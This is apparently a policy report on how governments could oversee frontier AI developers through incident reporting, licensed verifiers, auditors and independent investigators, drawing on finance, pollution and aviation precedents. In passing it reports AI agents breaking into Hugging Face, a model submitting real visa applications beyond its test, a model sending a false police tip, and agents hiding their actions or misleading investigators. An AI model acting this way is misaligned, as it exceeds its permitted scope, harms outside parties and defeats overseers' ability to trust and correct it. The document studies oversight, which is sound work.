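The review made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. One was to consider mandatory reporting, with fixed deadlines, of cyber incidents involving AI agents and of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against the developer's or user's intentions. Others concerned protection for companies that report incidents and near misses, and possible changes to the criminal law for serious misconduct.

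On the same day, the government announced that it would legislate to require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, publish safety frameworks and notify the government of incidents "rapidly". A new regulator would enforce these duties. None of this is law yet, and the government has not said which companies the rules would cover, what would count as an incident, how quickly companies would have to report one or when the rules would start.

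In this case the affected party was a government, and it still had to rely on the developer for an account of what the agents had done. It could examine its own website, but only OpenAI held the agents' records.

### Who has the information and the expertise

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, lists how the public had learned of recent incidents: independent research, government evaluators, and announcements by AI companies and by the companies that AI agents had broken into. Mandatory reports are not on the list, though companies may have filed some, since California keeps them confidential. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

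Until August 2026, the EU also depended on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to one model while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to another, Claude Mythos. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said the AI Office would make sure it got any access it needed once its enforcement powers began.

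The companies also hold much of the technical expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 13 writers, describes SB 53 as a law that trusts developers to design their own risk management for that reason. The report's notes on contributors show how small the pool of experts is: one writer now works for Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project now works for OpenAI. The revolving door can weaken a regulator, but here it also brought the office someone who had studied the law it has to apply. Three job changes are too few to show a pattern in either direction.

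### Who wrote the rules

The laws also took much of their content from the developers. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that it "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning the safety practices that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to follow. Wiener held talks with TechNet, a technology trade group, and Anthropic gave technical assistance, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. KQED titled its report on the signing *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

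OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53, though, according to McKay in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

Developers had more obvious success against an earlier bill, Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, as did eight members of Congress from California, who called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which has neither requirement. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, although he has an interest in saying so. Since the attack, OpenAI has called for SB 53 to be stronger.

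The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Of course the government should regulate AI* argues that AI companies welcome regulation when they have designed it. It cites the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 and OpenAI's proposal to make a federal standards centre the main overseer of AI. The column doubts the centre's independence because nearly every AI company belongs to a related consortium. Their membership is a reason to watch the centre closely, but it does not show that anyone has influenced the centre's decisions.

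### Two studies of capture in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

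Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in nine. Most interviewees worried about rules that would be too weak, and only three discussed using regulation to affect competition. One suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, because they would then spend little more on compliance while competitors had to catch up. More than a year later, Wiener's office described SB 53 in almost the same terms.

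These counts show what a small group of informed people believed. The researchers did not choose them at random, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. No general-purpose AI rules were being enforced in the United States or Europe at the time, so the interviews provide little evidence about how regulators treat the companies they oversee. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, and the researchers warned against reading their results that way.

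Birhane, Angius and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to sponsoring research, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They urged policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

The count depends on how the articles were chosen. The team took 25 from a private forum in which researchers shared news about AI regulation, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. These gaps suggest that the forum articles reflect what the researchers were looking for as much as what the industry does. The Reuters sample is better evidence, but it comes from a single news agency and from months when politicians and companies were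 debating AI rules in public.

The labels were also difficult to apply. Two people coded each article separately. Before discussing their answers, they agreed completely on 21 articles, partly on 44 and not at all on 35. They then settled the differences together, which corrected oversights but does not show that another pair would reach the same result.

The larger problem is that the 249 instances do not measure how often capture happened. The most common type outside public debate was avoiding the law, which includes breaking copyright or privacy rules, and a company may escape regulation this way without having influenced any regulator. Birhane and colleagues say that their work is descriptive and does not establish whether the mechanisms affected regulatory outcomes. It does show that the press often reports behaviour that could lead to capture.

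### Does this meet the test for capture?

Carpenter and Moss would first ask for an account of the public interest, and SB 53 provides one. Its opening section says timely reports should let the government monitor "ongoing and emerging risks" and lists AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers. The Hugging Face attack involved both, so the reporting threshold is too narrow for the law's stated purpose.

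There is a moderately strong case that California's policy shifted towards the industry's interests. The state moved from a bill with mandatory audits to a law without them, which benefited developers. But the earlier bill never became law, and an official who thought in 2024 that the risks were speculative could have preferred the lighter version without any pressure from industry.

The evidence of capture is incomplete. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 shows intent, but its effect is unclear because Newsom also had the letter from the members of Congress and his own concern for the state's technology industry. Nobody has traced the requirement of death or injury, which excluded the Hugging Face attack, to a request from a company. If industry did capture anyone, it was most likely the politicians who decided the law's terms. The Office of Emergency Services could only apply the threshold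 they gave it, so weak legal powers explain its conduct better than capture does.

The Commission asked the companies for more than they had volunteered, which also counts against capture so far. But its powers date only from August 2026, and neither regime has existed long enough to show a persistent pattern.

Dependence is much easier to establish. In California, the developer notices the problem, decides whether it must be reported, describes it to the state and writes the standard for judging its own conduct. That could lead to what Agrell and Gautier call soft capture, in which officials accept the developer's account to save effort. Outsiders would struggle to detect it. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the information will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers won't be able to tell whether the office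 keeps accepting the same developer's explanations.

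## Who should check an AI developer's claims, and who should choose and pay the checker?

California lets a frontier AI developer write its own standard and judge its own conduct, so many reformers want an outsider to check. Unlike Boeing's authorized representatives, an outsider would not be employed by the company it checks. But a firm the developer hires can lose the contract, and if it has only a few clients, it may fear that as much as an employee fears being fired. American finance and Indian pollution control both relied on checkers hired by the companies they checked, and in India economists tested an alternative.

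### Raters whom the banks paid

Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold the repayments to investors in slices. Losses fell on the bottom slice first. In a $1 billion pool with a bottom slice of $200 million, investors in the top $800 million lost nothing until losses passed 20% of the pool. Credit rating agencies, chiefly Moody's and Standard & Poor's, judged how large the bottom slice had to be for the top slice to deserve AAA, the highest grade.

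The bank chose the rating agency and paid it. If one agency wanted a cushion of 25% on a $1 billion pool and another accepted 20%, the second let the bank sell $50 million more of the pool as AAA. A strict analyst could therefore lose her employer the fee even when she was right. Richard Michalek, a former Moody's analyst, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that banks had asked Moody's to keep him off their deals.

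The subcommittee's 2011 report found that competition for this business had weakened the ratings. The three largest agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. More than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 2007 were later downgraded to junk, the grades for speculative investments.

Government recognition brought the rating agencies customers but did little to test their accuracy. The SEC had recognised certain agencies since 1975, and federal rules encouraged many institutions to hold highly rated securities, so investors wanted the AAA label even if they doubted it. In 2006 Congress gave the SEC power to register and inspect the agencies but barred it from regulating their rating methods.

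The failure was partly honest error. The agencies' models relied on data from years of rising house prices, and the subcommittee also blamed a staff shortage. But after Moody's and Standard & Poor's revised their models in 2006, they did not use the new versions to retest securities they had already rated. Retesting would have meant telling paying clients that their AAA bonds no longer qualified.

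### Auditors whom the factories did not choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The regulator licensed the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

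About half the factories kept the old system. The researchers assigned each of the others an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a factory could not choose a lenient auditor or withhold payment from a strict one. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

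Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems at once kept misreporting for the factories that had chosen them, so incompetence is unlikely to explain the old results.

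Factories in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical gap between one factory and the average. The worst polluters, which the regulator punished most heavily, cut their pollution the most. Honest reports therefore probably mattered because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

The re-checks made it possible to tell an auditor who found nothing from one who hid what he found, which Congress cannot do in Laffont and Tirole's model. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The engineers also had an easier job than an AI evaluator would, because they could put an instrument in the same chimney and read off a number.

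### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

The best-known American proposals resemble the old Gujarat system, in that the government would license private checkers and developers would hire them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that developers buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. Hadfield is an academic, and Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the buyers. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a related scheme, in which developers that opted in would need certification from an independent verification organization and would get some protection from liability in return.

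In July 2026 five members of the House of Representatives, led by Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill that would make such verification compulsory for the largest developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

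The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of checker. One is an auditor, which any developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire every year. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to open its records, systems and staff to the auditor, but could restrict copying and note-taking. The developer would then publish the report with redactions.

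The bill would also require any developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period to retain a licensed verification organization. This organization would judge whether the developer's precautions make each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, including for models that only the developer's own staff use.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, after finding that each was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for its assessments. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the verifier lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. In that last case, a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had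 ignored it.

That exception gives a verifier a reason to put bad news in writing, which Boeing's representatives lacked. But it could also encourage verifiers to list every weakness they find, and the WaMu examiners' experience showed that a long list can achieve little. The bill has a separate emergency procedure. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for renewable 90-day periods on a full finding.

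The bill's reporting duty is also broader than California's. A developer would have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours about the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. But the bill would replace the state laws on these subjects, so the verifiers, once licensed, would take over a job that Illinois has already given to independent auditors.

### What a market in verifiers would reward

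In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl says he thinks licensed verifiers would repeat the history of the rating agencies. He points out that an agency gained nothing by being strict, because banks would take their business elsewhere. The penalty for leniency came years later and never threatened the agency's survival. He expects verifiers to offer the lowest standard the government allows and to compete on speed and price.

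Customers might not correct this. Scholl notes that someone buying a building wants strict fire codes because a fire could destroy their investment. A company buying access to an AI model would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it might see a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer is focusing on useful features.

Suppose a verifier has five developers as clients, each paying $20 million a year. If a harsh report carries a one-in-four risk of losing the client, its expected cost to the verifier is $5 million a year. A lenient report costs the verifier money only if something goes wrong and the government traces it to the verifier, which then loses its licence and the whole $100 million a year. If the chance of that is 1%, the expected cost of leniency is $1 million. Strictness would be more profitable only if that chance were above 5%, and catastrophes are far too rare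 for it to be that high.

Fathom says its model holds developers and verifiers to one public standard and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work is inadequate. Scholl's account of accounting firms gives reason to doubt that a government would use this power, since governments have avoided destroying large firms for fear of leaving too few. That fear would be stronger with AI verifiers. If only three organizations were competent to assess the largest developers, closing one would remove a third of the country's capacity, and its clients would need a replacement before they could comply with the law.

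Advocates also argue that the government doesn't know enough to do the checking itself. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act because it would license experts instead of writing technical standards into a statute that could not keep up. This is a good argument for private testers, but not for letting the developer choose among them. Gujarat's trial also used private auditors, and the improvement did not require officials to get better at measuring smoke.

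Scholl argues that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods, because a better verifier would win no extra work. He is right about a pure lottery, but a government could re-check a sample of each verifier's assessments and send more work to those whose results were confirmed. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy, much as the Gujarat auditors did in the second year.

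Finance came close to trying this. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act only asked the SEC to study the idea, and issuers still choose their raters. The small number of AI developers would also be a problem. The researchers in Gujarat had hundreds of factories to allocate, while Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, describes the developers it covers as a "handful". With so few clients, each assignment would provide a large share of a verifier's income, and a verifier might be assigned the same developer again every year or two.

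### Checkers whom the companies invite

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord without any law requiring them to. The accord is a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). CNA (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

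The companies were therefore due to choose their auditors a month before they had to settle the standards. Each company selects its auditor, pays it, decides what it may see and can replace it. The same arrangement produced the false readings in Gujarat, even though auditors there needed a licence, which these auditors do not. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the question of who audits the auditors a giant loophole in the accord. The question is fair, although her company sells accredited AI assurance services and would gain from rules that kept out unaccredited rivals.

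Anthropic has asked for more than the accord provides. In June 2026 it urged Congress to require independent safety tests of AI companies' most powerful models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. In the same proposal, it also opposed blocking state laws unless Congress passed a rigorous federal one. A legal duty would stop developers from skipping independent tests when they were inconvenient, but developers could still choose an agreeable tester unless the law also took that choice away.

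Embedded evaluators can see more of a developer's work than visiting auditors can. Anthropic says it is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and is talking to other organizations, including Hugging Face. Someone with that access could see tests that a developer ran but left out of its report. The reviewers of the Hamaoka data did not have that access, so Chubu Electric could discard hundreds of simulations unnoticed.

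Anthropic chose METR and grants its access, and can presumably end the arrangement, since no American law requires it. Money may matter less than in an ordinary audit, because METR has in the past accepted free access and computing credits from developers but no fees. Control over access still gives the developer leverage, as OpenAI's limits on METR's Hugging Face inquiry showed. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission for its most interesting work has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. An evaluator that works among the staff for years may also come to share their assumptions, the risk that led the NRC to rotate its resident inspectors.

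### An industry body with the government behind it

A self-regulatory organization would take the choice of checker away from individual developers. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. Firms must join and pay its fees, and FINRA sends its own examiners. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for AI in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk praised the proposal. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering such a body in July, but that its funding and the SEC's role were still unclear.

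Supporters can point to the Frontier Model Forum, which, according to Lawfare, coordinates risk management among its members and includes every major American developer except xAI. But membership is voluntary, and no agency oversees the forum. Choosing an agency would be awkward. Another Lawfare article describes the SEC as the most experienced supervisor of such bodies, but says it has neither the expertise nor the security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. The article describes the Commerce Department, which would license verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, as leaning towards industry.

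Nuclear power offers the more encouraging precedent. In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a member of the advisory board of INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body, compares embedded evaluators with INPO's peer review. He concedes that AI companies would be reluctant to lend their best engineers to inspect rivals, but thinks enough top engineers care about safety to staff an independent body. He also worries that AI companies no longer expect the government to step in if they fail. This seriously weakens the comparison, because the NRC backed INPO.

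In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, former Treasury official Graham Steele (2026) accepts that these bodies could be one part of AI regulation but says they cannot replace public oversight. He warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. FINRA's record supports his caution. A special review in 2009 found that its examiners had missed chances to pursue warnings from several sources about Allen Stanford, a financier running a huge fraud. Stanford's firm could not choose its examiner, so the failure did not come from letting firms choose their checkers.

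In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that Meta's attempts to govern itself from about 2018 seemed intended to keep the government away. She wants mandatory testing and truly independent supervision. Ramzanali and Lenhart would create a new expert agency. A Cato Institute commentary worries instead that government control will expand. Congress gave stock exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves in 1934, with the SEC in reserve, and federal control grew from there. That history is reassuring for anyone mainly worried about capture, since it suggests the public supervisor can grow stronger over time.

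| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who controls access | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly auditor, FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | The law requires access; the developer can limit copying | The developer, by hiring another for the next audit |
| Verification organization, FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed pool | The developer | The law requires access at any time | The government, by revoking the licence |
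| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| METR team at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors, in METR's earlier work | Anthropic | Anthropic, presumably |
| Body modelled on FINRA | The body assigns its own staff | All members, through compulsory fees | The body's rules | No single member |

Only the last arrangement takes both the choice of checker and the payment away from the individual developer. The industry as a whole still pays, and its members would probably share an interest in lenient rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests dividing the funding by function. Only neutral funds would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers would pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use. Developers' money could then improve the tests without changing the standards.

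### What an honest checker could still miss

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out how outside auditing of AI companies could work. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that Congress set up after the Enron scandal to inspect the accountants of public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

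Several of the contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work and may benefit if demand for it grows. They also list limits on audits that would remain however auditors were paid. They grade audits on four levels, by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the first level, which they consider the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

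AI has had no equivalent of the Gujarat trial, in which researchers compared two ways of hiring the same kind of auditor. The nearest thing available is a simulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models a market with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, journalists and 51 groups of customers. Language models or fixed rules make each organization's decisions over 40 simulated months. When the evaluator kept its test questions and scoring weights private, its scores moved closer to customer satisfaction on most tests but further from it on a few.

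Dave and colleagues did not test who should pay the evaluator, though they note that payment by the companies can create a conflict of interest. The same method could compare payment rules, but the results would need the same caution. A simulated company behaves as its designers or the underlying language model make it behave, and Dave and colleagues built in a mismatch between what tests reward and what customers need. They describe the model as a source of hypotheses rather than a forecast. For example, a simulation might show that random assignment could backfire if there were only three verifiers, which would help a government decide what to watch for in a pilot. It could not measure how often real verifiers distort their reports. In Gujarat, finding that out required engineers to repeat the measurements.

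Anyone designing a pilot for AI would have to decide which parts of a verifier's work to repeat. A second team could rerun a developer's tests on the same model and compare the scores, which is similar to re-measuring emissions at a chimney. It would be much harder to re-check whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the judgement a verifier would make under the FRONTIER Act. Two honest teams could disagree about it, and a regulator could not easily tell a lenient verdict from a reasonable one. Random re-checks would therefore do more to keep verifiers honest about test results than about the conclusions they draw from them.

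## Which other design features would carry over to AI, and where does the comparison fail?

An honest checker sees only what its contract covers, and many of the warnings in the earlier cases went unreported or were not acted on for other reasons. Boeing had no duty to report its test pilot's slow reaction to MCAS, and the OTS did not enforce hundreds of its own findings about WaMu. Seven other design features address these problems. They concern the events that trigger a report, the bodies that receive it, the authority's duty to answer, the investigator, the company's staff, the officials' careers and the authority's funding.

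GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. Governments would also make it easier to trace an AI agent to its developer, specify which data developers must keep, and try out legal protection for candid early reports. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made the repairs and shared the lessons. None of the seven recommendations concerns which agency receives the reports, where its officials worked before or who funds it.

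### Triggers based on observable facts

In a November 2012 simulator test, the test pilot took more than twice as long to respond as FAA guidance assumed. Boeing's engineers could tell themselves that this was not a safety problem, but they could not have disputed the response time. If a rule had required a report whenever a test exceeded an assumed response time, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA almost six years before the first crash.

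Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine American industries and found that vague triggers help firms avoid reporting. Carmakers required to give the road safety regulator documents about safety defects denied that the defects existed or that they were related to safety. One later recalled cars for the problem the regulator had identified. The best measurements come from data breaches. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not disclose them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. Complaints are an indirect measure of safety, but the wording of a trigger evidently matters.

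Harm is a poor trigger for reporting because it is rare. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. But reviewing near-miss reports takes staff. If an authority expected two harmful AI incidents a year and the same ratio held, it could receive 600 near-miss reports. At five working days each, reviewing them would occupy about 14 people full time.

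In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. It counts even if nobody outside the developer is harmed. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

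In one example, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. California's definition would probably not cover this, because nobody was hurt, but the federal one probably would.

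The words "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" still leave the judgement to the developer. A stricter rule could name events that can be checked in the records, such as an agent contacting a machine outside its test network or altering its own activity log. The rule would also have to cover internal use. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, warn that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. They fear a repeat of the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge that two researchers found in Japanese nuclear governance before Fukushima.

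A reporting trigger has no effect until somebody notices the event. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. California's reporting period starts at discovery, so a company that seldom searches its logs has longer to report an event than one that searches them daily. If developers had to report when an event happened as well as when they found it, the authority could at least see how long discovery took.

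### A second recipient

NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and nobody outside it had both the tsunami estimates and a duty to act on them. A second recipient would help only if it got the same information directly. The FDIC did not, because the OTS controlled its access to WaMu's loan files. Companies would not have to file everything twice. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes accident reports through a single contact point and forwards them to the responsible agencies.

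The second recipient could also do a different job from the first. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, quotes Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, as saying that the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities for fear that a report would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what the company knew and when, so it is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. Wei and Heim found that few systems succeed at both punishment and learning. One agency could therefore receive compulsory reports of serious incidents, while a body without enforcement powers collected confidential reports of near misses, as NASA does from pilots.

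The federal government is building a different kind of reporting system. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, it then gave the job of designing the reporting process to Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the War Department. His office develops military technology, so it has its own reasons to want more capable models.

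The state offices in California and New York are the obvious second recipients of reports, since neither exists to promote AI. But California may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, and the FRONTIER Act would replace the state laws on the subject, so the federal government could end up as the only American recipient.

### A deadline for the authority

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident but sets no deadline for the Office of Emergency Services to respond. The nearest precedent for such a deadline is the rule that the transportation secretary must answer the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days, which has produced replies more often than action. WTOP's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026) reports that the board has recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where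 nearby aircraft are. After the 2025 collision near Washington, a Senate bill to require it fell one vote short in the House. The House passed a rival bill in April 2026, and *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the two chambers were still negotiating in July.

A deadline has more force if something happens automatically when the official does nothing. The capital rule that IndyMac escaped through backdating worked this way, because it applied without a supervisor's decision. An OTS official helped the bank get around it, which suggests that the rule had force, but also that somebody outside the agency needed to check the figures.

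An AI authority might have 30 days to order a remedy or record its reasons for not doing so. If it did neither, the report could go automatically to a legislative committee. The consequence of missing a deadline has to encourage careful review. The NRC can now lose fees if it reviews a reactor licence slowly, which rewards a quick answer even if it is a bad one. California's office also has no power to demand records, so it could meet any deadline by copying the developer's explanation.

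### A separate investigator

In 2000 Japanese officials asked TEPCO to investigate an accusation against itself. The NTSB exists to prevent this kind of self-investigation. It can blame the government as well as companies, and it blamed the FAA for the Washington collision.

AI has no equivalent. In Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. Representative Greg Casar asked the company for its logs in August, and on 2 September his office complained in a letter that OpenAI had failed to release them (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A single member of Congress cannot compel a company to release records.

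Two bills would each create a board to investigate cyber incidents. Senator Edward Markey's would set up an independent five-member board with subpoena power, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The board would publish its findings and run a voluntary, anonymised scheme for reporting near misses. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which two members of the House introduced in November 2026, would instead put a board inside CISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that this board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and could not assign liability. Both bills focus on cyber incidents, so it is unclear whether either board could investigate an AI agent that did damage without breaking into a computer.

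An investigator would also need unusual access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to hide what they had done.

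Aircraft wreckage stays much as it fell, but a developer can retrain a model or delete its logs within days, so GovAI wants rules on what to preserve. Re-running the model may not show what happened either. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, can reward it for misleading testers and investigators. They say that science has no reliable way to minimise this.

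### Staff, careers and money

Hamaoka is the clearest case for a staff channel, because a whistleblower revealed what Chubu Electric's submission concealed. But ASRS, the best-known staff channel, has proved hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 American railway companies took part, and that some of them left because they thought it ineffective. The railway scheme depends on employers because staff can use it only if their company signs up, whereas a pilot can write to NASA whether or not her airline approves.

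Removing the name from a report would also protect AI staff less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots could have filed any given report, whereas only a dozen people may have worked on a training run. Opening the channel to contractors and outside evaluators would make writers harder to identify, because more people could have filed each report. Unions help to run several of the FAA's other reporting programmes and can defend members who use them, but AI companies have virtually no unions.

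Limits on officials' careers are meant to address the movement between regulator and industry that critics noticed at the FAA and in Japan. The NRC's rotation of resident inspectors and the no-return rule at Japan's NRA are precedents, but none of the earlier cases isolates the effect of such rules. The NRC already rotated its inspectors when it let Davis-Besse keep running.

An AI authority could bar officials from handling a former employer's reports and make them wait before joining a company they had overseen. A complete ban on hiring from industry would be unwise because so few people understand AI models. Congress is instead considering a companion to the ROOT CAUSE Act that would recruit AI specialists to CISA from the private sector, universities and research institutions.

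Who funds a regulator matters less than the OTS's history suggests. WaMu paid 12 to 15% of the OTS's revenue, and if five AI developers split the cost of an authority equally, each would pay 20%. But a bank could leave the OTS for another supervisor, whereas a developer cannot leave New York's regime by moving its headquarters. The Federal Reserve was also slow to act on SVB, even though it did not depend on bank fees. Taxpayers could fund the authority instead, but a hostile government might then cut its budget, as the White House has proposed for the NRC's inspector general.

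| Feature | Failure it answers | Evidence that it works | AI equivalent | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable triggers | Boeing's unreported simulator test | Moderate: complaints fell after states closed a gap in their breach laws | Report any agent that leaves its test network or alters its logs | Late detection; too many reports for a small staff |
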